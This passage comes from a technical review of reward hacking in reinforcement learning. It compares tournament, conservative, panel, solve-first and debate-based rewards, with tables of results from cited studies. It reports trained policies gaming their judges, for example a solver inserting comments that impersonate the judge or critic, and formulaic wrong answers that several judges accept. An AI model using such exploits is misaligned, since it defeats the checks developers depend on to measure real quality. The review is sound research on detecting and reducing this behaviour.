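Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a cleaner comparison for text in *Tournament-GRPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports and used the same judge, Qwen2.5-72B, throughout. One reward was a report's win rate over all pairs in a group of eight. Another came from repeated knockout tournaments, in which a report earned a point each time it advanced.

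| Training reward | Score after 600 steps | Score after 1,100 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| One overall score | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Rubric scores | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Rubric scores, each normalised separately | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament (average of ten versions) | 47.1 | 51.8 |

The policy trained on one overall score eventually lost its whole gain over the untrained model, which scored 32.1. Comparing reports worked much better, but so did scoring them separately and normalising each rubric score. The best of the ten tournament versions scored 55.1, but four scored below the simple win rate. The same model served as both training judge and evaluator, so the scores can't show whether any of these rewards reduced exploitation.

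In *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, Lim and Gandelsman (2026) used win rates to train a language model that controls an image generator without changing it. The policy's main task was to rewrite the user's prompt for different stages of generation. The win rates came from Gemini 3 Flash, which compared every pair of pictures in a group of eight. The researchers also trained policies on scores from HPSv3, the preference model that favours attractive pictures over accurate ones. The table shows how often each policy's pictures beat those made with the generator's default settings.

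| Generator | Training reward | Wins according to Gemini | Wins according to HPSv3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Gemini win rate | 60.1% | 52.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | HPSv3 score | 37.7% | 65.4% |
| FLUX.1 | Gemini win rate | 60.3% | 57.5% |
| FLUX.1 | HPSv3 score | 12.5% | 67.5% |

Training on HPSv3 improved the model's results under HPSv3 but worsened them under Gemini, a clear sign of reward hacking. Given a request for a black-and-white picture, HPSv3 scored a colour picture higher than one that followed the request. Training on Gemini's win rates improved results under both judges. But the two rewards used different judges, and Lim and Gandelsman didn't train on separate scores from Gemini, so the benefit may come from a better judge rather than from pooling.

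Win rates from Gemini and HPSv3 also conflicted in one case. When the policy wrote only the negative prompt, which describes what FLUX.1 should avoid, it won 62.3% of comparisons according to Gemini but 35.0% according to HPSv3.

Human preferences gave some support to the main result. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, people preferred the trained policy's pictures to the default ones 59.5% of the time on prompts with contradictory content, such as a dragon blowing water, and 55.8% of the time on ordinary prompts. The study collected 511 judgments across four comparisons. If the judgments were split evenly among the comparisons, each percentage has a margin of error of about 9 points.

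### Costs and order effects

Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for eight outputs and 120 for 16. In *Pref-GRPO*, judging pairs took 7 seconds per training step with groups of eight, compared with 3 seconds for separate scores, and 22 seconds with groups of 16, compared with 5. A knockout tournament of eight needs seven comparisons, so three tournaments take 21. A grid needs one extra call, but the judge sees each picture at a reduced size, where small defects are easy to miss.

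A shared list can reduce the number of calls while making each one longer. For 12 pictures in blocks of four, the basic version of cascaded error counting takes four calls instead of 12. Each call includes four generated pictures, the original photographs and, after the first call, a growing list of defects.

Judges may also favour an output because of its position. Lim and Gandelsman had Gemini judge each pair in both orders, which doubled the number of calls to 56 per group, and counted any disagreement as a tie. Yang and colleagues shuffled the reports before every round. If the order is random, a preference for the first position adds noise but doesn't consistently reward any one kind of output, so it is less dangerous than a preference for dark pictures.

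Pooling can reduce other noise. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) had a judge assign rewards four times to the same eight responses for each of 500 prompts. The variance between repeats was 0.026 when the judge scored responses separately and 0.016 when it ranked them together. Part of that drop could reflect a narrower range of rewards, an effect that GRPO would cancel out. Training on win rates can also work despite some random error. When *Pref-GRPO* reversed 10% of comparisons at random, the benchmark score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9.

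### Rivals and shared blind spots

A pooled reward depends on which rivals the policy happens to produce. In a single knockout tournament of eight reports, the second-best has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and finishing with no points, like the worst. Repeating the tournament with new pairings reduces this problem.

Win rates can also reverse a direct comparison. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the group contains A, B and three near-copies of C. A beats only B, so its win rate is 25%. B beats all three copies of C, so its win rate is 75%. Training then favours B over A, even though the judge prefers A to B.

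Relative rewards also make over-optimisation harder to see. If every comparison has a winner, or a tie counts as half a win, the average win rate is always 50%, whether the outputs are improving or getting worse. Yang and colleagues warn that their tournament rewards can't show whether training has converged. A developer needs a fixed point of comparison, such as outputs from the untrained model.

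Bias is the most serious limit, because a judge that favors dark pictures can pick the darker one in every pair. Comparison can also create new ways to exploit the judge, since one output may change how it evaluates another, as the made-up requirements did in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues.

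## What do conservative rewards achieve?

A conservative reward lowers the score when scorers disagree or an output is unfamiliar. Such rewards have reduced over-optimisation in several experiments that measured final quality. However, they don't help against an exploit that every scorer overrates, and they penalise good outputs that look doubtful. Giving zero when the judge's output is unreadable and deriving the size of the penalty from a formula are supported only by design arguments or theory.

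### Three ways to err low

Suppose several scorers rate the same output. The usual way to combine their scores is to take the mean, which isn't conservative. Three rules that are:

- Minimum: reward = lowest score
- Mean minus spread: reward = mean − λ × standard deviation
- Unanimity: reward = 1 if every scorer accepts the output, otherwise 0

The weight λ sets how much disagreement among the scorers lowers the reward. If the scorers compare pairs of outputs, requiring unanimity means training on a pair only when they all pick the same winner.

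Here is how the rules treat an honest output and two exploits, with λ at 1 and a pass mark of 0.5:

| | Honest output | Exploit that fools two scorers | Exploit that fools all three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scores | 0.70, 0.72, 0.68 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.92 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Mean minus spread | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 0 | 1 |

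The mean gives the first exploit a higher reward than the honest output, and all three conservative rules reverse that order. Every rule fails against the second exploit. The minimum and the mean minus spread give it a higher reward than the honest output, and unanimity gives both the same reward.

Under GRPO, a conservative rule helps only if it lowers doubtful outputs more than the others in their group.

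The scorers also need a common scale. If the third scorer gave everything 0.4 less than the others, the minimum would always be its score, and the other two would have no influence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that reward models trained on preferences have this problem, because the training data fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt. They added a training term that pulls each model's scores towards zero.

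### Tests with several reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these rules using the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. They trained five small proxy models on the same data with different random seeds, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

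With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 replies, using the proxies' minimum score or penalising disagreement between them did not lead to over-optimisation. Using their mean score did when the labels were noisy. For proxies with 44 million parameters, all three ways of combining scores beat a single proxy, by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on the zero point of the gold model's scale, so the shape of the curves is better evidence than the size of the gain.

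Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method than GRPO, and found that the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the final gold score. With a single proxy, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which did noticeably lower the score.

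Disagreement among the proxies suggests why the rules helped. With noisy labels, the variance of the proxies' scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 during training on their mean, but only by about 20% when the reward penalised variance. Training on the mean apparently pushed the model towards outputs that only some of the proxies overrated.

Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with real human preferences. Taking the minimum score worked worse overall, though the differences between rules were generally small, and the plain mean was usually at or near the top. The conservative rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on one summarisation task. Reinforcement learning still led to reward hacking in some runs, including exploits that all five reward models scored too highly. This study also tested more than the training reward, using two outside models to measure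 quality. Most of the benefit seems to have come from using several reward models, whatever the rule for combining their scores.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum-reward approach to DPO. Each policy trained by DPO implies its own reward, and the method optimises against the lowest of these rewards.

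### How large should the penalty be?

Coste and colleagues penalised the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, so the right weight depends heavily on the scale of the scores. For the exploit that fools two scorers, the variance is 0.062, and a weight of 0.5 lowers the reward only to 0.72, still above the honest output's reward. If the scores ran from 0 to 100, the same weight would lower the exploit's reward from 75 to −233.

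Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the earlier rules from one formula:

reward = −β × log(average of e^(−score/β))

β controls how cautious the reward is. A very large β gives the mean of the scores, and a β close to zero gives their minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. One suggestion is to set β to the weight of the KL penalty, which would leave nothing to tune.

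The variance version can be far too harsh when the scores aren't normally distributed. With β at 0.05, the full formula gives a reward of 0.45 to the exploit that fools two scorers, while the variance version gives it 0.13, well below the lowest score any scorer gave it. The variance is also hard to estimate from a handful of scorers. With five, the typical error is about 71%.

This is a theoretical result, without a training experiment to support it. Hahami and colleagues also note that the formula needs scorers whose disagreement reflects how wrong they are likely to be. If the scorers make the same mistake, the formula treats their agreement as certainty and applies almost no penalty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about averaging: if the scorers share a bias, adding more of them leads to the policy that best satisfies that bias.

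### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

A developer with only one reward model can penalise outputs unlike those on which it is reliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on the policy's ordinary answers. The second network predicts badly on unusual answers, so its error serves as a measure of doubt:

conservative score = reward model's score − λ × squared prediction error

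They generated up to 512 answers per question with Llama-3.2-3B and chose one by its score. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct, with the best number of candidates and with 512. The second network was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions.

| Choice based on | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 |
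|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline, and correct answers are a better measure of quality than another model's opinion. But on two of the three tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. This suggests that the reward model was a poor guide to these problems, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what caution adds to a good reward model. The experiment also tested only selection among answers, and a policy trained against the conservative score could learn to produce bad answers that look typical.

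Another approach builds the caution into the reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, repeatedly picked the outputs their reward model scored highest and retrained it to score them lower relative to a reference policy's outputs. A second training term required the model to keep predicting the human preferences in its data, which stops it from lowering every score. When they used the retrained model to select summaries, the share preferred to human-written ones rose from 32.0% to 39.2%.

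### Unanimous judges and unreadable verdicts

In *VLIC*, Sargent, Gao and colleagues (2025) used unanimity to train an image compressor. The compressor reconstructs each picture twice, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides which reconstruction is closer to the original. To reduce noise, Gemini compares each pair in both orders and with three random seeds. LPIPS, a small network that measures how similar two pictures look, also picks a winner. Training uses the pair only if Gemini and LPIPS agree.

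When the two scorers disagree about a pair, that pair has no effect on training. This is milder than taking the minimum of their scores, which would push the policy away from a doubtful output. A trick that fools only one scorer is therefore neither rewarded nor discouraged.

People compared the results with those of a compressor trained on LPIPS alone. At strong compression, the unanimous version had an Elo rating of 858 and the LPIPS-only compressor 838. At weaker compression, the ratings were 1,112 and 1,103. These gaps correspond to the unanimous version winning about 53% and 51% of direct comparisons.

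That test shows a small benefit from adding Gemini to LPIPS. The benefit of requiring agreement is less clear, because training on Gemini's choices alone did about as well on automatic measures. It was slightly better on two measures of realism and slightly worse on two of closeness to the original. Sargent and colleagues report no human ratings for the Gemini-only version.

A judge's verdict can also be unreadable, for instance because it breaks the required format. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, give the response a reward of zero when this happens. Guessing a score from the broken verdict might reward responses that confuse the judge. Leaving the response out of the update would penalize the policy less, but would let it avoid low scores by making the judge's verdict unreadable.

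The rule does harm when the judge makes the error. Suppose seven of eight equally good responses get 0.6 and the eighth gets zero because the judge made a formatting error. The eighth then has an advantage of −2.65, and the others have +0.38 each.

The trained policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 25.2% to 33.9% on GPQA and from 50.1% to 52.9% on a mathematics benchmark. These tests have fixed answers, so the gains show better final quality. But Bhattarai and colleagues never trained a policy without the zero rule, so the rule's contribution is unknown. Rubric reward rose much more, from 26.1% to 71.7%, though the same judge supplied both these scores and the training reward.

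### Limits on the policy

A KL penalty is also a form of caution, but it treats distance from the starting policy as the sign of danger. In PPO, it is commonly subtracted from the reward of each output:

reward = score − β × log(new probability ÷ original probability)

If training has made an output 100 times more likely, the natural log of that ratio is 4.6, so the penalty subtracts 0.046 from the output's reward when β is 0.01 and 0.92 when β is 0.2. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the larger penalty would cancel almost any improvement. The penalty is the same whether the output is an exploit or a better answer that the starting policy rarely gave.

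Xu and colleagues argue that KL limits restrict some policies too much and others too little. When they used PPO with their retrained reward model and no KL penalty, the policy moved far from its starting point but generally matched or beat other current methods on summarisation. It clearly beat them on film reviews, where the true reward was available.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalises outputs whose internal features in the reward model are far from those of the starting policy's outputs, relative to how much those features normally vary. This penalty is closer to a measure of uncertainty about the score, because rewording an output adds little penalty if the features barely change.

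For image generators, He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures whose scores look most suspicious. They compare each picture's win rate within its batch under the training reward with its average win rate under two other reward models, Aesthetic and ImageReward:

doubt = win rate under the training reward − average win rate under the other two

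A picture that beats 95% of its batch under the training reward but only 30% and 40% under the other two models has a doubt of 0.60. If only the other two models score a picture highly, its doubt is negative and it is not penalized.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on GenEval, which checks whether a picture shows the requested objects in the right numbers and positions. The full method also gives extra weight to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group. All trained models in the table received 2,000 training steps.

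| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| KL penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

The selective penalty kept the full gain on GenEval and prevented much of the damage. It didn't prevent all of it, since HPSv3 and PickScore were still slightly below their starting values. The ordinary KL penalty raised both, but at the price of a smaller gain on GenEval. (That run also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which made little difference by itself.)

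The paper also reports good results on Aesthetic and ImageReward, which it calls unseen metrics. The policy didn't train on their scores directly, but training used those scores to choose which pictures to penalise, so these results are weaker evidence than those from the two preference models in the table. None of these comparisons included human ratings.

GARDO also periodically resets the reference policy to the current one, so the KL penalty never limits how far the policy can move in total. In a second task, drawing legible text, extending training from 600 to 1,400 steps raised text accuracy from 0.92 to 0.96 but lowered the HPSv3 score from 9.75 to 9.51. Longer training might slowly bring back reward hacking.

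Early stopping constrains the policy by limiting how long it trains. It loses reward, as described earlier, and it can't help with an exploit that takes over before the policy has learned anything useful.

### Can caution make hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that a more cautious first stage of training can lead to more reward hacking in the next. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B with DPO, each with a different penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and then trained each one further on the average score of three reward models. Their measure of hacking rose with the strength of the penalty, from 31 to 43 to 146. They suggest that a cautious first stage makes the policy's outputs less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to improve without hacking.

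The evidence is weak. Three values would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. The measure is the relative rise in the reward minus the relative rise in true accuracy, counted only when positive, but this difference was negative for most of training. It fell as low as −3 million in the least cautious run, which suggests that the starting reward used as the divisor was close to zero. The proposed explanation also fits poorly, because the three policies' outputs were almost equally varied after the first stage, and the most cautious policy's outputs became slightly more varied during the second.

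### The price of caution

The clearest drawback of conservative rewards is slower learning. He et al. trained generators to draw between one and nine objects, then asked them for ten. The original model got ten right 1% of the time. The table shows how often each generator drew the right number.

| Training | One to nine objects | Ten objects |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 28% | 1% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.04 | 41% | 9% |
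| KL penalty, weight 0.01 | 56% | 27% |
| No KL penalty | 77% | 28% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% |

The stronger penalty limited both the trained skill and how well it extended to a new number. Counting is easy to check, so these are real losses of quality.

Strict checking catches more errors but also rejects more good work. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) has a model check a proof several times and rejects the proof if any check finds an error. This judged proofs better than a majority vote, which barely helped. If each check has a 30% chance of finding a subtle error, at least one of five independent checks will find it 83% of the time, but a majority will find it only 16% of the time. However, if each check also wrongly rejects 5% of correct proofs, the five together reject 23% of them.

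The researchers say that false alarms are rare with current models, but they tested only proof checking and did not train a policy on the verdicts. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) treats false alarms as a more serious problem, because models that look for errors in published papers raise many that experts don't confirm. Its method rejects a solution only if a separate check confirms a suspected error, and it explicitly limits the share of valid solutions rejected. A developer could do the same for a training reward by collecting outputs known to be good and choosing the strictest rule that still accepts, say, 95% of them. The limit would hold only for outputs like those in the collection, and a policy in training may produce good outputs of a new kind.

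Yu and colleagues object to methods that keep the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the original, because these methods discourage unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Yu and colleagues instead penalize individual answers, but their penalty can also reject a correct answer reached in an unfamiliar way.

The last worry is that conservative rewards favour dull outputs. Suppose three scorers give a bold picture 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and each gives a bland one 0.6. Using the minimum score as the reward favours the bland picture, although two of the three scorers much prefer the bold one. If tastes differ, disagreement between scorers can be a sign of originality as well as of an exploit.

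There is little direct evidence for this effect, and GARDO's image experiments suggest the opposite for KL penalties. Training without a penalty cut the diversity score from 21.8 to 15.6, while the ordinary penalty kept it at 21.7. Without the penalty, the model had settled on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures, so staying close to the starting model preserved variety. This result is not evidence about the minimum or the mean minus spread, which don't hold the policy near its starting point and could still favour outputs that no scorer rates badly.

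## Do several judges catch what one misses?

A panel of judges catches mistakes that only one of them makes, but it misses the mistakes they all share, and training then rewards outputs that exploit those. Judges from different model families share many mistakes, so adding judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Giving a judge the right answer, making it solve the problem first, or training a critic to oppose the policy worked better in the few experiments that tried these methods.

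### What independence would give

Suppose three judges each wrongly accept 20% of bad outputs. If their errors are independent, only 0.8% of bad outputs (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) pass all three.

Suppose instead that a tenth of bad outputs fool every judge, and that each judge independently accepts one in nine of the rest. Each judge still accepts 20% of bad outputs, but all three accept the same output only 10.1% of the time. With a hundred such judges, 10% of bad outputs would still get past all of them. If the policy learns to produce only outputs that fool every judge, the panel will accept everything it produces, whatever rule combines the scores.

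Kohli (2026) tested whether judges make independent errors in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. If their errors had been independent, all nine should have been wrong together on fewer than one item, but this happened on 51. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

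A standard formula from survey statistics converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ 4.1). At that correlation, no number of judges could be equivalent to more than about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.39).

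Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable interpretations. But on a separate test of choosing the better of two replies, the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes. Kohli didn't train a policy against the panel. Training could make the shared errors matter more, because a policy can learn to produce the cases that fool every judge.

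Voting also discards correct verdicts when the majority is wrong. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that operate a computer. At least one judge in the pool was right in 99% of cases, yet a majority vote of the top three beat the best single judge by only about a point.

### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors in panels of reward models. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text each model saw. They then trained five reward models from each, using the same preference data and again varying the seed. This let them compare panels whose five reward models came from different pretrained models with panels whose five came from the same one.

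The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed more about outputs that one of them had selected for a high score, especially when they had been pretrained separately. In one summarisation test, the researchers chose summaries by best-of-n sampling and had a larger reward model compare them with the original policy's. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time when a single reward model scored the samples, 87.3% when a panel of models with shared pretraining did, and 90% when the panel's models had been pretrained separately.

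Policies trained on the more varied panel still found exploits that every member rewarded:

- A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half its replies as lists, compared with 8% of replies in the preference data.
- A policy trained to summarise wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied longer passages from the source.
- A policy trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

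Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree mainly about outputs near the boundary between good and bad in their training data, but extrapolate in the same direction far from that boundary. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and all five models apparently extended that preference to summaries much longer than any in their training data.

### Judges from different families

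Language models from different companies might differ more than copies with different seeds. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this by training Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. The model answered grade-school math problems from GSM8K and judged its answers without seeing the correct ones. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

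Zhou measured real progress with a hidden check, a program that compared each final answer with the dataset's answer. Its results were not given to the judge or used in training. The required answer format suppressed the policy's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors that the judge could overrate.

After training, the judge accepted 94% of answers to the 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers, the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated.

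Zhou then had judges from two other families score the same answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the three runs. The last row is the product of the three judges' rates, which is the share that all three would be expected to accept if their errors were independent.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
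| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| All three accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |
| All three accept, if independent | 23.9% | 47.2% |

This run was the most favourable to the panel. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training.

Zhou describes the errors as a shared blind spot. The table supports this most clearly before training, when the panel accepted nearly twice as many wrong answers as it would have if the judges' errors were independent. After training, the larger problem is how many wrong answers each judge accepts. Even if their errors were independent, three judges with these acceptance rates would have let through 47% of wrong answers, and requiring all three to agree was barely stricter than using Llama alone.

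Training against the panel didn't help either. In separate runs, Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judges accepted. Accuracy did not change, but the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge not used in this training accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

The size of the effect depends on how often the policy is wrong, because a judge can't accept more wrong answers than the policy gives. When Zhou let policies reason step by step, they started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and after training the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and their true accuracy was only 9 to 13 points.

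Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, saw a similar failure when they averaged judges' scores instead of requiring agreement. They trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO. The reward was the average log-probability that four models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, gave to "Yes" as the answer to "Is the answer correct?" The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, and accuracy improved at first. Then accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, as with a single judge. The policy had again learned formulaic reasoning that most judges endorsed even though the answers were wrong.

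### Wrong pictures that three judges accepted

Vision-language judges can share errors too. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) asked whether choosing the best of several pictures can replace reinforcement learning. Stable Diffusion 3.5 made 16 pictures for each of 398 prompts, and a vision-language model, InternVL3.5-8B, picked one. Bhatnagar compared this pick with a single picture from the same generator after Flow-GRPO training. People then labelled both pictures as correct or wrong without knowing which method had produced each.

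Three vision-language judges and one detector-based judge marked the same pictures. The detector-based judge finds the objects in a picture and checks their number, colour and position by fixed rules. The last column shows the trained generator's lead over the picks, in percentage points.

| Judge | Wrong picks accepted | Wrong pictures from trained generator accepted | Correct picks accepted | Trained generator's lead |
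|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | – | – | – | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.7% | 18.8% | 95.0% | −0.5 |
| Idefics3-8B | 32.2% | 17.7% | 86.4% | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.1% | 14.6% | 90.7% | 1.5 |
| Detector | 13.6% | 9.4% | 78.9% | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B and detector | 11.0% | 7.3% | 77.9% | 10.1 |

All three vision-language judges accepted about a third of the wrong picks, roughly twice their rate for wrong pictures from the trained generator. In a second check with newly drawn pictures, they accepted 36% to 41% of the wrong picks and 7% to 10% of the trained generator's wrong pictures. People again put the trained generator ahead, this time by 6.5 points. Idefics3-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B put it only 0.8 points ahead, and Qwen3-VL-8B put it 3.5 points behind.

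This is probably because a vision-language model had already chosen each pick over 15 other pictures, so the wrong picks tended to have flaws that such models overlook. The picker and the two Qwen judges share a family of language models, but Idefics3 is built on Llama and made much the same error. The larger Qwen judge did little better. These rates don't show whether the three judges accepted the same pictures, so we can't use them to work out how many errors a unanimous panel would have let through.

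The detector erred in the other direction, rejecting more of the correct picks than of the correct pictures from the trained generator, mostly because of its colour check. The generator had trained on a reward from a similar detector, so it may have learned to produce colours that such a check recognises easily.

Requiring both kinds of judge to pass a picture reduced the share of wrong picks accepted only slightly, from 13.6% with the detector alone to 11.0%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the share would have fallen to 4.7%. The combination also rejected 22% of the correct picks.

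Only a human check revealed which way each judge erred. Two of the labellers agreed on 98 of 100 pictures, though most pictures had only one label. Bhatnagar tested selection but did not train a generator against these judges, so the study doesn't show how much higher training would have pushed the error rates.

### Solving the problem before judging it

According to Zhou, the maths results arise because a judge that sees an answer scores how plausible it looks, not whether it is correct. Telling the judge to work out the answer itself and reject when uncertain made little difference. On a sample of 128 problems, it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

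Requiring the judge to write down its own answer first, and to accept only a match, reduced this to 1.2%. The judge could see the policy's answer throughout, but hiding that answer until the judge had finished its own worked just as well. On the full test set, the judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. This gives a limit:

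false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

The judge solved 93% of the problems, so if it had judged independently, it should have accepted at most 7% of wrong answers. It accepted 71.9%, so seeing the policy's answer must have influenced its verdict.

In three runs that used this method as the training reward, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

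Part of the improvement may come from giving the judge room to calculate. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens and had to return only two scores and an explanation. A judge with more room for reasoning might have done better even without committing to an answer.

The method also depends on a judge that can solve the task. Zhou tested this by having judges choose among 16 programs and measuring how far the judge's acceptance rate for the chosen programs exceeded their true pass rate. When the judge committed to a solution first, this gap fell from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but rose from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion. The method is also harder to apply to essays and pictures, because two good ones need not match.

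### Giving the judge the right answer

A developer who has some correct answers can show them to the judge. Rentschler and Roberts, who used the policy itself as the only judge, did this for 1% of training prompts and largely prevented the late collapse. When they did it for 10%, accuracy remained stable.

They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The logarithm in their reward may also explain why so few known answers were enough. If a judge that has the answer gives "Yes" a probability of 0.001, the reward is −6.9. Raising the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 on another prompt adds only 0.095, so one exposed error cancels about 70 such gains. Training with a reward between 0 and 1 might require more known answers.

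Better information can also prevent wrongful rejections. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". They made the judges strict so that the models would learn to abstain, but the judges also doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire.

A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers on this topic. After training, the models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they could name before, even though those questions were not in the training set. Training with a judge that was given the reference answer caused no such loss.

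That comparison isn't quite fair to the panel, because the judge with the reference used a more lenient threshold. Single judges without the reference also caused no loss at that threshold, but they barely improved the models' overall results on new questions. The judge with the reference improved those results more.

### Training a critic to oppose the policy

The members of a panel all have the same job, whereas debate adds a critic that is rewarded when the policy fails to convince the judge. This reward encourages the critic to look for errors the judge would miss on its own.

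Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote a solution as the solver, then read it and wrote a short objection as the critic. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then decided whether the solver's final answer was correct. Training never changed the judge, and neither the judge nor the training reward used the true answers.

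The judge voted eight times on each debate:

solver's reward = share of votes for the solver

critic's reward = 1 − solver's reward

If six votes favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25, before any penalties for format or length. After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first response and discards the critic.

Suppose that, without a critic, the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 80% of wrong ones, so a correct solution earns only 0.10 more expected reward than a wrong one. If a critic's objections reduced those rates to 80% and 30%, the difference would grow to 0.50, and training would push the policy much more strongly toward correct solutions.

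The researchers compared debate with training on the judge's verdict alone and with training on the true answers. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdict alone and training on the true answers.

With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its responses included them. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

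Some of the stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Smaller updates alone could delay reward hacking, and training with only the judge at the lower rate would show by how much. The 45% is also rough, because it comes from three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with true answers.

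### How the critic can fool the judge

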